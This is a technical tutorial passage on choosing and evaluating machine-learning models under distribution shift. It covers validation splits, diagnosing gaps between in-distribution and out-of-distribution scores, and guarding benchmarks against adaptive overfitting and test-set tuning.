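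With small training sets, it made little difference which period was used to select models. From around a million rows, neural networks selected on the training period could get worse on the later test data as the training set grew, while still improving on new rows from the training period. This was clearest for weather, flight delays and cooking times. Models made of decision trees were less affected. When Rubachev and colleagues selected on the later period instead, results on the test data generally improved or levelled off.

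Part of the reason is that different sizes of network do best under the two kinds of validation. In a separate experiment with 95,700 networks, larger ones scored better when validated on the training period, and their advantage increased with the amount of data. On the later data, networks with around 100,000 parameters were already close to the best on most datasets. This may be because a large network trained on millions of rows can learn fine details of the training period that don't hold afterwards.

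The importance of model selection varied between tasks. On cooking times, increasing the data from 10,000 to nine million rows reduced the error of one type of network by less than 3%, even with validation on the later period. A small loss from poor model selection can therefore cancel most of the benefit of collecting more data.

Camposampiero and colleagues got the opposite result in their study of new combinations of attributes such as shape and colour. Models selected with in-distribution validation had test accuracy that was on average 9.26 percentage points below the best they reached at any point in training. The gap was slightly larger with out-of-distribution validation, at 9.97 points.

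The validation data probably explains the difference. The flight-delay validation set had about 100,000 flights from 2023, which falls between the training and test years and so should share some of the changes that affect 2024. Camposampiero and colleagues validated on a single held-out combination of attributes. Even with many images of blue cubes, for example, a model's accuracy on them may predict its accuracy on small red spheres poorly.

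A small calculation shows how much the number of domains matters. Suppose model A is on average 2 points better than model B on new domains, but the difference between them varies from domain to domain with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the differences follow a bell curve, the chance that validation puts A ahead is:

| New domains in the validation set | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 69% |
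| 4 | 84% |
| 16 | 98% |

Pooled validation has less of this random variation, but it may be consistently biased towards one model. If it scores A higher, even for the wrong reasons, it will select the right model almost every time and do better than validation on one new domain. If it scores B higher because B exploits a fault in the training data, it will select the wrong model almost every time, and even one new domain is a better guide. A developer who knows of such a fault therefore has good reason to stop using pooled validation, but should look for several domains without the fault rather than rely on one.

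### Splitting the data by clusters

Leaving out domains requires a record of where each example came from, and that record may miss the differences that matter. Two hospitals may prepare tissue in the same way, while one hospital changes its method halfway through a year. Napoli and White (2024), in *Clustering-Based Validation Splits for Model Selection under Domain Shift*, let an algorithm find the split instead:

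1. Train a network on all the available data and use its internal features to represent each example as a list of numbers.
2. Divide the examples into a training set and a validation set that are as different as possible in these features. Fix the size of the validation set, here 20% of the data, and keep the share of each label the same in both sets.
3. Train the candidate models on the training set and choose the one that does best on the validation set.

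They measure the difference between the two sets by the distance between their average features. Let S be all n examples, T the training set with n_T examples and V the validation set with n_V. Let μ be a set's average and SS the sum of squared distances from it. Then

$$\|\mu_T-\mu_V\|^2 = \frac{n}{n_T\,n_V}\left[SS(S)-SS(T)-SS(V)\right]$$

SS(S) and the sizes of the sets are fixed, so the averages are farthest apart when each set is as uniform as possible. The standard clustering method k-means makes sets uniform in this way. Suppose four examples have the values 0, 1, 4 and 5. Splitting them into {0, 1} and {4, 5} gives averages of 0.5 and 4.5, which are 4 apart. The formula gives the square of this distance, (4/4) × (17 − 0.5 − 0.5) = 16. Splitting them into {0, 4} and {1, 5} gives averages only 1 apart.

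Napoli and White trained 5,160 models on five image datasets and one of whale sounds. The last column below gives the share of the gap between random splits and oracle selection that each method closed, averaged over the datasets:

| How they chose the validation set | Average accuracy on the target | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 74.7% | 0% |
| One domain left out | 75.6% | 28% |
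| By clusters | 77.7% | 55% |
| From the target (oracle) | 80.1% | 100% |

A second version of the clustering method closed 47% of the gap. The results are encouraging, but the standard errors are about 12 points for leaving out a domain and 6 for clustering, so the two methods differ by only about two standard errors. Napoli and White also deliberately chose datasets and training methods with a large gap to close, so many projects would have less to gain.

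The choice of split also affects training. With oracle selection, models trained on the data left after removing a domain averaged 76.9%, compared with 80.1% after a random split and 80.4% after clustering. Removing a whole domain makes the training data less varied, while clustering can leave some examples from every domain. DomainBed avoids part of this loss by retraining on all the domains with the chosen setting, but it still chooses that setting using models trained on fewer domains.

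Clustering can't supply examples that the data lacks. No split of the blood test data, for example, would put a healthy older man in the validation set. The algorithm may also separate the examples by something irrelevant, such as image brightness, because it splits them by the largest difference in their features. The developer should look at examples from both sets to see what separates them.

### Where to use a few target examples

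Sometimes a developer can label a few hundred examples from the target distribution. The developer could use these examples to train the model, to choose between models, or to test the final one. Using the same example for all three would make the final score too optimistic, so the best use depends on what the project lacks.

If someone needs a trustworthy accuracy figure before releasing the model, the developer should set aside the test examples first. At 80% accuracy, the estimate has a standard error of 4 percentage points with 100 random examples and 2 points with 400.

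Using the remaining examples for validation makes sense if the candidates already include a good model. *When few labeled target data suffice* (2025) analyses the choice between M models using n labelled target examples. The extra error from having to choose grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log M}{n}}$$

Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 therefore multiplies this term by only 1.7, and quadrupling the number of examples halves it. But the result assumes that at least one candidate handles the shift correctly.

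If none does, the target examples are more useful for training. *Few-shot Adaptation to Distribution Shifts By Mixing Source and Target Embeddings* (2023) studies training with 2 to 32 target examples per class and argues that a small amount of target data is often essential, because shifts can take any form. The paper still uses separate target examples for the final test. Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2025), in *Train on Validation (ToV)*, use the target examples less directly. They briefly train a language model on them, find the examples in the larger training pool where its predictions change most, and select those for the real training. In most of their experiments, this gave a lower error on the target than other selection methods.

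Rubachev and colleagues tried both uses on three of their datasets, after restricting the training data to make the shift larger. They took between 5,000 and 40,000 rows from a period closer to the test period and gave them as extra examples to TabPFN, a pretrained model that reads its training data as context. They used the same rows to tune an ordinary neural network and decide when to stop training it. TabPFN improved a lot when it had little other data, and more of these rows helped it more, but its results on the target got worse as the original training data grew. The neural network was generally more stable and improved with more training data, though it gained little from a larger validation set. The two models differ in other ways, so this isn't a direct comparison of the two uses, and they leave the best division of the rows as an open question.

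A developer can run a short experiment to settle whether target examples are more useful for training or for choosing a model. They train one model with half of the available target examples and an otherwise identical one without them, then compare both with the existing candidates on the other half. If the candidates score between 70% and 74%, and adding target examples raises one of them from 72% to 80%, the examples are more useful for training. If the candidates range from 55% to 82% and the extra training adds one point, the examples are more useful for choosing a model.

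Cross-validation lets the developer use the same target examples for both training and model selection. With 300 target examples, for example, they could keep 100 for the final test and cross-validate on the other 200, adding the original data to the training parts each time. This scores each setting on all 200 examples, and the developer then retrains on all of them with the best setting. Examples from the same person or machine should stay on the same side of every split.

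### Which rule to use

| Data available | How to choose a model | When this is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| One domain, no target data | Pooled validation, with a cluster-based split as a second opinion | The training data lacks the cases that matter |
| Two or three domains, no target data | Pooled validation, after checking how the leading models do on each domain when it is left out | All the domains share the known fault |
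| Many domains, and the target is another of the same kind | Compare pooled validation with the average over left-out domains, and prefer the latter if the known fault varies between domains | The target differs from the training domains in a new way |
| Dated records, for use in the future | Validate on the latest period and train on earlier ones | Conditions change suddenly after the validation period |
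| Varied data with no record of its origin | Cluster-based split | The clusters reflect an irrelevant difference |
| Unlabelled target inputs that overlap with the training data | Pooled validation with importance weights | A few examples carry most of the weight, or the labels are wrong |
| About 100 labelled target examples | Keep them for the final test if anyone needs an accuracy figure, and otherwise use them to compare a short list of very different models | The leading models are only a few points apart |
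| A few hundred labelled target examples | Set aside a test set, then use cross-validation on the rest | The examples come from too few people, places or dates |
| Thousands of labelled target examples | Train on most of them and hold out the rest at random for validation and testing | The target changes after the developer collects them |

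## Interpreting a gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores

After choosing a model, a developer usually has a score on held-out data from the training distribution and a lower score on out-of-distribution data. The known fault in the training data may not explain the whole gap, and other causes need different remedies. For example, more varied training data won't help if the labels in the out-of-distribution set are wrong.

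### What can cause a gap

| Cause | What to compare | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | Training examples and held-out examples from the same distribution | Most of the extra errors already appear on the held-out examples |
| Spurious correlation | The same examples with and without the suspected cue | The model does worse without the cue, and a model that never learned the cue does not |
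| Harder examples | People, or a model trained on target data, on both sets | They lose about as much as the model does |
| Noisier labels | Recorded labels and careful new labels, on both sets | The gap shrinks when the new labels replace the old ones |
| Changed task | Similar inputs from both sets | The correct answers differ, even after careful relabelling |
| Chance | Scores across domains and repeated training runs | The gap is no larger than the usual variation |

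Before running these comparisons, the developer should check that the score means the same thing on both sets. In the earlier spam example, more of the flagged mail was legitimate only because spam had become rarer. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a popular fake-news dataset, reports that a classifier's F1 score collapsed on new topics, partly because positive articles had become rare and its threshold no longer suited the data. Average precision, which needs no threshold, fell less, from 0.9995 to 0.9475. The audit reports this fall as the real loss, but average precision also tends to fall when positives become rarer, so the real loss may be smaller. AUROC depends on neither the threshold nor the share of positives, though a high AUROC doesn't show that the current threshold is usable.

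### An extra held-out set

A developer who compares only the training error with the target error can't tell overfitting from distribution shift, because the target examples are both new to the model and from a different distribution. Ng (2022), in *Machine Learning Yearning*, separates the two with an extra held-out set, which he calls the "training dev set". The developer shuffles the training data, sets part of it aside and doesn't train on it. Suppose people make almost no errors on the task, and three models have these error rates:

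| | Training examples | Extra held-out set | Target data | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1% | 1.5% | 10% | Mismatch between the distributions |
| Model 2 | 1% | 9% | 10% | Overfitting |
| Model 3 | 10% | 11% | 20% | Poor fit to the training data, and mismatch |

Model 1's error rises by 0.5 points on new examples from the training distribution, then by another 8.5 points on the target distribution. Model 2's error rises by 8 points and then by 1 point. Mismatch means only that the error rises when the distribution changes, so the increase could come from a shortcut the model learned, harder examples, noisier labels or a changed task.

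The extra set must not contain near-copies of training examples, like the overlapping windows in the silver-mine study. Otherwise its error will be too low, and overfitting will look like mismatch. The developer also has to measure all three errors on the same model, before any retraining that includes the extra set.

Sometimes the model does better on the target. Ng's lecture *Bias and variance with mismatched data distributions* gives illustrative error rates for a speech recogniser that learned mostly from general recordings and works in a car's rear-view mirror:

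| | General speech | Speech in the car |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4% | 6% |
| Model, on examples it trained on | 7% | 6% |
| Model, on new examples | 10% | 6% |

People find the car recordings harder, but the model already does as well as people on them. The developer might have spent months working on the 10% error for general speech, which matters much less for this product.

### Testing for a shortcut

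A developer can test for a suspected shortcut by changing only that cue. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) takes classifiers trained on recordings in which an unrelated sound tends to accompany a label, and tests them on recordings with and without that sound. It runs the same test on classifiers trained on clean data, which are a useful control because the extra sound could make the recordings easier or harder for any model. Suppose a classifier scores 92% with the sound and 74% without it, while its clean counterpart scores 85% and 84%. Reliance on the sound then explains about 17 points of the 18-point gap.

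Edited pairs can be used the same way for text. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025), a model that judges how two sentences relate scored 89.4% on the original data and 81.6% on a set of edited pairs. It got both members of a pair right only 63.5% of the time, a larger weakness than the 7.8-point drop suggests. A model given only the second sentence never got both right, because the edits changed the correct answer without changing that sentence.

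### Telling difficulty from shift

A human baseline can show whether the new examples are harder for everyone. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, tested more than 100 models on SQuAD, where the task is to answer a question by selecting words from a passage. They collected new questions by almost the same procedure as the original ones, using passages from Wikipedia, the *New York Times*, Reddit and Amazon reviews. Members of the team also answered about 1,000 questions from each set, after practising on 500. These are F1 scores, which here measure how far an answer overlaps with an accepted one:

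| | Original SQuAD | New Wikipedia questions | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.1 | 92.4 | 92.1 |
| XLNet | 95.1 | 92.3 | 81.7 |
| BERT-Large | 92.7 | 90.8 | 80.8 |

People scored 3.0 points lower on the Amazon questions than on the original ones, while the models scored 17.4 points lower on average. Most of the human drop also appears on the new Wikipedia questions, so it probably has little to do with Amazon reviews. People scored only 0.3 points lower on the Amazon questions than on the new Wikipedia ones, while XLNet scored 10.6 points lower. Reweighting the models' scores to match each new set's mix of answer types explained only a small part of the drop. These models date from 2020 or earlier, but comparing model scores with human scores in this way works for any task that people do well.

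For tasks where people can't provide a useful baseline, such as predicting the properties of molecules, a model trained on target data can provide one. In the wheat study by Koh and colleagues, the model trained on European fields scored 77.1% on new photos of those fields. Including target photos in the training data raised accuracy on the target by about 14 points, but left it about 14 points below the score on European fields. So roughly half of the gap comes from the shift and the rest from harder photos. The shift's share may be larger, because the model trained with target photos also had to learn European fields.

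Unfamiliarity and difficulty lowered accuracy by very different amounts in different places. On photos from Saskatoon in Canada, adding target data raised accuracy only from 77.1% to 78.3%, so the shift did little harm there. On one set from Kansas State University, accuracy rose from 48.9% to 73.3%. On one set from Maricopa, where leaves hid some of the wheat heads, accuracy rose from 16.0% to only 34.7%, so those photos were both unfamiliar and hard.

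Training on target data doesn't always help. Koh and colleagues also used records of police stops in New York to predict whether a pedestrian suspected of carrying a weapon had one. Performance varied widely by race and location, and training on the groups with the worst results didn't reduce the differences. Black and Hispanic pedestrians had the worst results even though they made up more than 90% of the stops. The researchers suspect that the data is noisier for some groups, possibly because of biased policing.

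Wrong labels can create a gap even if the model is equally accurate on both sets. Suppose there are two possible labels, the model's true error rate is e, and a share ν of the recorded labels is wrong at random. Then

$$\text{measured error} = e(1-\nu) + (1-e)\nu$$

A model with a true error of 5% appears to have an error of 14% if a tenth of the labels are wrong. Carefully relabelling a random sample from each set would reveal the labelling errors.

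### Fine-tuning on a few new examples

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, offer a less expensive test than training a new model. They briefly train the existing model on a small number of examples from the new set, then measure it again on both sets:

| After fine-tuning | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The gap closes and the original score holds | The training data lacked such examples |
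| Neither score changes much | The model can't easily learn what the new set requires, or the labels are unreliable |
| The original score falls | The two sets conflict, or the new set has a shortcut of its own |

In one test, the only change to the data was adding the phrase "and true is true" to a sentence. Training on 100 such examples closed over 90% of the gap for one model, so the original failure was weak evidence that it couldn't understand sentences. The same model hardly improved when trained on misspelled sentences, which suggests a more basic weakness.

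On a test set of problems with numbers, fine-tuning on 100 examples closed the whole gap but lowered the original score. The closed gap was misleading. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules could score over 80% on that set, so the model had probably learned similar rules instead of arithmetic.

### Changed inputs and changed answers

A model trained to predict who has a job was right 70% of the time in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland. The two states have different populations, but similar people may also have different chances of being employed. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, separate these effects by comparing similar people. They define a shared distribution S that favours inputs common in both places:

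$$s(x) \propto \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

Let r_P(x) and r_Q(x) be the model's average loss on input x in the training and target distributions. The gap is then

$$R_Q - R_P = \left[\mathbb{E}_S r_P - R_P\right] + \mathbb{E}_S\left[r_Q - r_P\right] + \left[R_Q - \mathbb{E}_S r_Q\right]$$

Here is an invented example with three age groups:

| | Share of training data | Share of target | Share of S | Error in training distribution | Error in target |
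|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 60% | 30% | 50% | 10% | 15% |
| 40 to 64 | 40% | 40% | 50% | 30% | 35% |
| 65 and over | 0% | 30% | 0% | unknown | 45% |

The overall error is 18% in the training distribution and 32% in the target. Weighted by S, the error is 20% with the training outcomes and 25% with the target outcomes. Of the 14-point gap, 2 points arise because the target has more people who are hard to predict but of kinds the training data covers. Another 5 come from a changed relation between inputs and outcomes, and the remaining 7 come mostly from people over 65, who were missing from the training data.

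Each part of the gap suggests a different remedy. The developer could reweight the training data to reduce the first 2 points, and collect data on older people to reduce the last 7. The middle 5 may require new labels from the target, or another feature that explains why similar people have different outcomes. Noisier target labels would also increase this part, so the developer should check them before concluding that the task has changed.

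A small average gap can hide a larger one within a subgroup. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) describes a toxic-comment classifier that was only 1.3% less accurate on comments mentioning women than on other comments. A statistical test gave evidence that changed inputs lowered accuracy by more than 5% in a subgroup containing at least 5% of the comments. It gave no such evidence for changed labels.

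### Uncertainty across domains

Suppose a model scores 90%, 88%, 91%, 70% and 86% at five new hospitals with 2,000 patients each. The average is 85%. Treating all 10,000 patients as independent gives a 95% interval of ±0.7 points. But the hospitals' scores have a standard deviation s of 8.6 points, about ten times what the sampling of patients alone would produce. Treating the k = 5 hospitals as the sample gives

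$$85 \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{k}} = 85 \pm 2.78 \times \frac{8.6}{\sqrt{5}} \approx 85 \pm 11$$

where t is the multiplier for a 95% interval from five values. If the model scored 92% on its training distribution, the narrow interval would make the 7-point gap look certain, while the wide one includes no gap at all. Ten hospitals with 1,000 patients each and a similar spread would narrow the interval to about ±6.

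The wide interval applies to claims about hospitals in general. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (2017) explains that this kind of adjustment assumes the population of interest includes groups outside the sample. If the model will serve only these five hospitals, in equal proportions, ±0.7 is the right figure for its average accuracy.

Related test questions cause the same problem. With m examples per group and a correlation of ρ between scores in the same group, the variance of the average grows by a factor called the design effect:

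$$\text{deff} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, repeatedly drew 100 maths problems from a benchmark that has many variants of each template. The score's standard deviation was 2.7 points with 100 templates and 9.2 with ten. The ordinary 95% interval was about equally wide in both cases, but with ten templates it contained the true score only 51% of the time. Qiu used pilot data to estimate the correlation between problems from the same template (ρ) at 0.74, which gives a design effect of 7.7 and an interval 2.8 times as wide. These wider intervals contained the true score close to 95% of the time.

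Test data with very few groups can't show how much scores vary between groups. When Qiu estimated intervals for a coding benchmark by resampling whole software repositories, the intervals contained the true score 53% of the time with two repositories and never with one. Earlier results on other groups can be used to estimate the variation instead.

A large test set can still contain few groups. The Istella search data used by Rubachev and colleagues has about 600,000 test pairs of a query and a document, from only 860 query groups. Even with a correlation of 0.1 within groups, those pairs would give only about as much information as 8,500 independent ones.

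Estimating the difference between two models can be much more precise than estimating either model's score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends analysing the differences between models on the same questions, and the same method works for hospitals. If another model scores 88%, 87%, 88%, 67% and 85% at the five hospitals, it trails the first model by 2, 1, 3, 3 and 1 points. The average difference is 2 points, with an interval of ±1.2, even though each model's own average is uncertain by about 11 points.

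### What to report

1. Give the in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores for the same trained model, with the same measure. Include any human baseline or model trained on target data, so that readers can judge how much of the gap comes from difficulty.
2. Give each domain's score and number of examples. State the number of domains beside the total number of examples, and say whether the interval covers new domains or only the ones tested.
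3. Name the worst domain. One model in the study by Koh and colleagues had an average accuracy of 92.2% on online comments but only 56.0% on its worst group. Small domains need caution, however. If a model is 85% accurate everywhere and each of 20 domains has 50 examples, the worst score will typically be around 76% by chance.
4. Explain how the evaluation set was made, including where the inputs came from, what anyone edited or removed, who supplied the labels and which shift the set should test. Say whether anyone used it to choose the model.
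5. Describe any differences in what the labels mean between domains. This is among the issues covered by TRIPOD-Cluster, a 19-item checklist for medical prediction models set out in *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*. If the hospital that scored 70% defines the disease differently from the other four, its low score may not be the model's fault.

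## Protecting the evaluation set from reuse and gaming

An out-of-distribution score is informative only if the developers haven't tailored the model to the test. If they choose settings based on that score, or exploit the way the test was built, they can raise the score without making the model better at the task. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops measuring well once people make it their target.

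### How researchers gamed VQA-CP

In visual question answering, a model receives an image and a question about it, and chooses from a list of a thousand or more answers. It can often guess the answer without the image. In the original VQA dataset from 2015, for example, most questions that begin "Is there a" have the answer "yes". The VQA-CP benchmark (for "changing priors") is meant to penalise such guessing. Its designers sorted the questions from VQA v2, a later version of the dataset, into 65 types by their first few words. They then grouped questions with the same type and answer, and assigned each group at random to the training or test set. As a result, answers that were common in training tended to be rare in the test. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey, gives the example of bananas that are yellow 80% of the time in training and 20% of the time in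 the test.

Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, found three bad practices in the research that used this benchmark:

1. Most methods exploited the known construction of the test. Some used a question's first words to decide which answers to avoid.
2. VQA-CP had no official validation set, so most researchers chose their settings on the test set.
3. To check performance on ordinary data, researchers retrained the method on VQA v2 and tested that second model instead of the first.

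To show how far these practices could inflate a score, Teney and colleagues built some very simple methods. One ignores the image, inverts the frequency of each answer in the training data, and draws an answer at random. Another uses an ordinary trained network but rules out its top answer. A third adds a regulariser, which pairs training questions with random images and penalises the network for still giving the correct answer. They set its strength by the overall test score. These are the accuracies in per cent:

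| | Yes/no, test | Number, test | Other, test | All, test | All, held-out training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 43.0 | 12.2 | 44.0 | 38.8 | 64.7 |
| Random answers, inverted frequencies | 83.3 | 49.3 | 0.0 | 31.8 | 24.4 |
| Network without its top answer | 82.4 | 27.6 | 22.3 | 40.6 | 30.9 |
| Network with regulariser | 83.9 | 41.6 | 44.2 | 55.4 | 54.2 |

The random answers beat every published method in the comparison on yes/no and number questions, where the best published scores were 72.8% and 31.1%. The regulariser's overall score of 55.4% also beat the best published one, 52.0%, but almost none of its 16.6-point gain over the ordinary network came from the "other" questions, which have too many possible answers for guessing to work. On held-out training data, the same network was 10.5 points worse.

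A weaker regulariser may have brought a small real improvement. When Teney and colleagues trained and tested only on the "other" questions, the best regulariser strength raised the test score by 2.0 points and lowered the in-distribution score by 2.3. The 2.0-point gain is probably a slight overestimate, because they used the test score to choose the strength.

### Why retraining hid the loss

VQA v2 pairs each question with two images that have different answers, so "yes" and "no" are about equally common. A method that inverts the training frequencies has almost nothing to invert there. Suppose that for one type of question, the answer is "yes" 80% of the time in the training data and 20% of the time in the test. Random guessing would then have these accuracies:

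| Guesses drawn from | Held-out training data (80% yes) | Test (20% yes) | Balanced data, after retraining (50% yes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training frequencies | 68% | 32% | 50% |
| Inverted frequencies | 32% | 68% | 50% |

The real results follow this pattern. On yes/no questions in the held-out VQA-CP training data, inverting the frequencies lowered the accuracy of random answers from 70.1% to 55.4%. After retraining on VQA v2, it lowered accuracy only from 65.6% to 64.1%. The overall drop in accuracy from the regulariser similarly shrank from 10.5 points to 2.7, so researchers who looked only at retrained models would have thought it did little harm.

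The remedy takes little extra work. Teney and colleagues recommend holding out 8,000 training questions and testing the same trained model on both these and the out-of-distribution test. Yet *Eliminating the Language Bias for Visual Question Answering with fine-grained Causal Intervention* (2024) still uses VQA v2 scores to check that its method doesn't overcorrect, although VQA v2's balanced answers can hide overcorrection.

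### How repeated use inflates a score

Adaptive overfitting is the inflation of a score caused by repeated choices made with the same evaluation set. Some of it is luck, because the best score among many models is usually too high. Suppose k models all have a true accuracy of a, and each measured score has a standard error of σ. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the expected best score is

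$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best}] = a + c_k\,\sigma, \qquad c_k \le \sqrt{2\log k}$$

where c_k is the average size of the largest of k draws from a standard bell curve. It is 1.54 for 10 models, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. With a true accuracy of 80%, the expected best scores are:

| Models compared | 1,000 test examples | 10,000 test examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 81.9% | 80.6% |
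| 100 | 83.2% | 81.0% |
| 1,000 | 84.1% | 81.3% |

The inflation can be much larger if developers use earlier scores to design later models. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes/no questions, and someone submits 1,000 sets of random answers. The best set will score about 55%. If the person instead reverses every set that scored below 50% and takes a majority vote on each question, the vote will score about 79% on this test, though it would score 50% on new questions. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) shows that with n test examples, the error from comparing k fixed models grows at most in proportion to √(log k / n), but the guarantee becomes exponentially worse in k when each model can depend on earlier scores.

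### Why a distribution shift can make this worse

Out-of-distribution tests often cover few domains. Suppose 100 models have the same average accuracy across hospitals, but each model's accuracy at a given hospital varies around that average with a standard deviation of 4 points, independently of the other models. If the test covers one hospital, the model that scores best will appear about 10 points better than it is on average, however many images that hospital supplies. With 16 hospitals, this gap falls to 2.5 points. New images from the one test hospital wouldn't reveal the problem, because the chosen model does perform well there.

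Looking at the test set also gives developers a bigger advantage under a distribution shift. With a random split, the settings that do best on the validation set are usually close to the best for the test set, so tuning on the test set gains little. Teney and colleagues point out that under a shift the two sets may favour very different settings. In their experiment, a stronger regulariser raised the test score while lowering the in-distribution score.

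Constructed shifts may also follow a rule that developers can exploit. VQA-CP, for example, inverts the answer frequencies, and knowing this was enough to raise accuracy on yes/no questions by 40 points without looking at the images. Because the gain comes from the rule, it would reappear on a new test set built the same way. Only a test set with a different shift, or no shift, would show that the method fails elsewhere.

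### Where reuse has done little harm

Researchers have tested models on the standard image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for years, so the theory suggests that the scores could be badly inflated. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building new test sets, following the original procedures as closely as possible. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, but the models' ranking stayed nearly the same.

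To find the cause, Recht and colleagues divided the difference between the old and new scores into three parts: adaptive overfitting to the old test, a difference between the two distributions, and chance. The new sets were large enough to rule out chance as the main cause. Each extra point on the old test went with 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. If the newer models had improved mainly by fitting the old test images, their advantage over older models should have been smaller on the new images. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest new images, they almost exactly reproduced the original ImageNet scores.

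Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, used 36,000 models to measure how much tuning on the test set inflates scores. For each of eight model designs on five datasets, they tried 30 random settings and picked the best one twice, once by validation accuracy and once by test accuracy. They repeated this 30 times with new splits. Choosing on the test set inflated the test score by an average of 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.8 points on RTE, a language dataset with only 2,767 examples. On CIFAR-10, both methods gave the same test score in 48% of runs, nearly always because they picked the same setting.

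Tuning every design on the test set left the best design unchanged on all five datasets, and only two pairs of neighbouring designs in the rankings swapped places. But tuning one design on the test set and its rivals on validation data moved it ahead of at least one rival in 18 of 40 cases. So a leaderboard may still rank models correctly if everyone tunes on the test set, but not if only some do.

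*The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) cites a study of machine-learning competitions on Kaggle that found no significant adaptive overfitting in the classification contests. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes an exception, a particle-physics contest on Kaggle in which one team adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. The team led the public leaderboard but came eighth on the data the organisers had kept back.

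One explanation for the small effect is that models tend to make the same mistakes, as *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) argues. With 1,000 test examples, the best of 100 equally good models looks 3.2 points too good if the chance errors in the models' scores are independent, but only 1.0 point too good if those errors have a correlation of 0.9. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) finds that a test with many possible answers is also harder to overfit. This fits the VQA-CP results, where random guessing worked on yes/no and number questions but not on the others.

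These explanations are weaker under a distribution shift. On Camelyon17, models with similar accuracy at the training hospitals differed widely in accuracy at a new one, so a developer who picked the model that scored best at the new hospital could gain much more than they could by luck on a random split. Fregonara and colleagues used only random splits and random settings, so their results don't cover shifts or more deliberate attempts to raise a score.

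In a case from July 2026, Koleiev and colleagues deliberately tuned a single model on the test data for the ADMET leaderboards, which rank predictions of how the body handles drugs. The model reached the top ranks. According to the directory page *TDC ADMET Group*, these leaderboards use scaffold splits, in which the test molecules have different core structures from the training molecules. The case shows that test tuning can succeed on an out-of-distribution leaderboard, but not how often people do this or how much the distribution shift contributed.

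### Using different shifts for validation and testing

The first defence is to use one out-of-distribution set for choosing models and another for the final score. For a natural shift, the developer could validate at some new hospitals and test at others. For a constructed shift, the two sets should also differ in how they were made. If VQA-CP had inverted the training set's answer frequencies for both validation and testing, developers could have learned from the validation set to invert those frequencies and then done well on the test set. A better test might have used photos from a new source.

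This leaves less data for each purpose, and if the validation shift differs too much from the test shift, developers may select the wrong model. *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques* (2021) found that methods designed to reduce bias were very sensitive to the choice of tuning data. It is important to know whether a method works only when tuned on the test distribution, because developers usually won't have data from the distribution the model will face in use.

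### Limiting what the test reveals

Developers can also limit how often they check the test set, as DomainBed does by allowing one check for each of 20 hyperparameter settings. This is easy to do, but the best score will still be inflated. With 1,000 test examples and a true accuracy of 80%, the best of 20 equally good models will score about 2.4 points too high.

Another option is to reveal less after each submission. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a leaderboard that shows a new score only when a submission clearly improves on the previous best. Developers then learn little about other submissions, which protects the test but makes it less useful for finding faults. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness in the method that can cause severe overfitting when the test set is small. Gal notes that people can overfit even when they learn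 only whether they did better than before, so competitions still need separate private data for the final score.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a reusable holdout, which adds random noise to its answers. The developer never sees the holdout data and can use it only through a program that works as follows:

1. The program measures a model's accuracy on the training set and on the holdout set.
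2. If the difference is below a threshold, such as 4 points with a little random noise, it reports only the training accuracy.
3. If the difference is larger, it reports the holdout accuracy with some noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

For example, if a model scores 85% on the training set and 83% on the holdout set, the developer sees 85%. If the holdout score is instead 70%, the developer might see 70.6%. The developer therefore learns very little about the holdout set unless the model has overfitted the training set.

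In one experiment, Dwork and colleagues gave each of 20,000 examples 10,000 random features and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. They used half of the examples for training and half as the holdout set. A simulated analyst kept the features that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. This classifier scored over 63% on an ordinary holdout set. With the reusable holdout, the reported accuracy stayed within about 4 points of the true accuracy. In a second experiment, 20 of the features helped predict the label, and the analyst could still find a good classifier using the reusable holdout.

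The reusable holdout's formal guarantee requires a lot of data. Suppose a developer wants to test 100 models, expects up to 10 to overfit, and wants every estimate to be within 10 points of the truth with 95% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality requires about 415 examples if the models are fixed in advance, while the theorem from Dwork and colleagues for the reusable holdout requires about 14 million. Their experiment worked with a holdout set of only 10,000 examples, but it used settings that the theorem doesn't cover.

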